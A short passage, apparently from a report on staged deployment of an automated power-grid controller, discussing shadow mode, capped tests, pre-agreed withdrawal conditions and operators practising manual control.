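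A new model version would go back to shadow mode, though perhaps for a shorter time if it behaved almost exactly like the old one. The owner should write down the conditions for withdrawal before the controller first acts, because agreeing on them will be harder once the controller is saving money.

The early stages can't supply all the evidence that the later ones need. In shadow mode, the grid never responds to the controller's proposals. Tests with a small limit may show that a controller is harmless without showing that it is useful, as happened when the team capped BPA's damping controller at 25 MW. At every stage, some of the evidence of how the controller would perform in emergencies will have to come from simulation, so a utility may reasonably stop at the fourth stage.

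Withdrawal is easy up to that point because the grid doesn't depend on the controller. Cassiadoro and colleagues list the ability to take manual control among the things operators need before they accept a tool. To have that ability, operators would have to practise switching the reactors themselves, even when the controller is working well.
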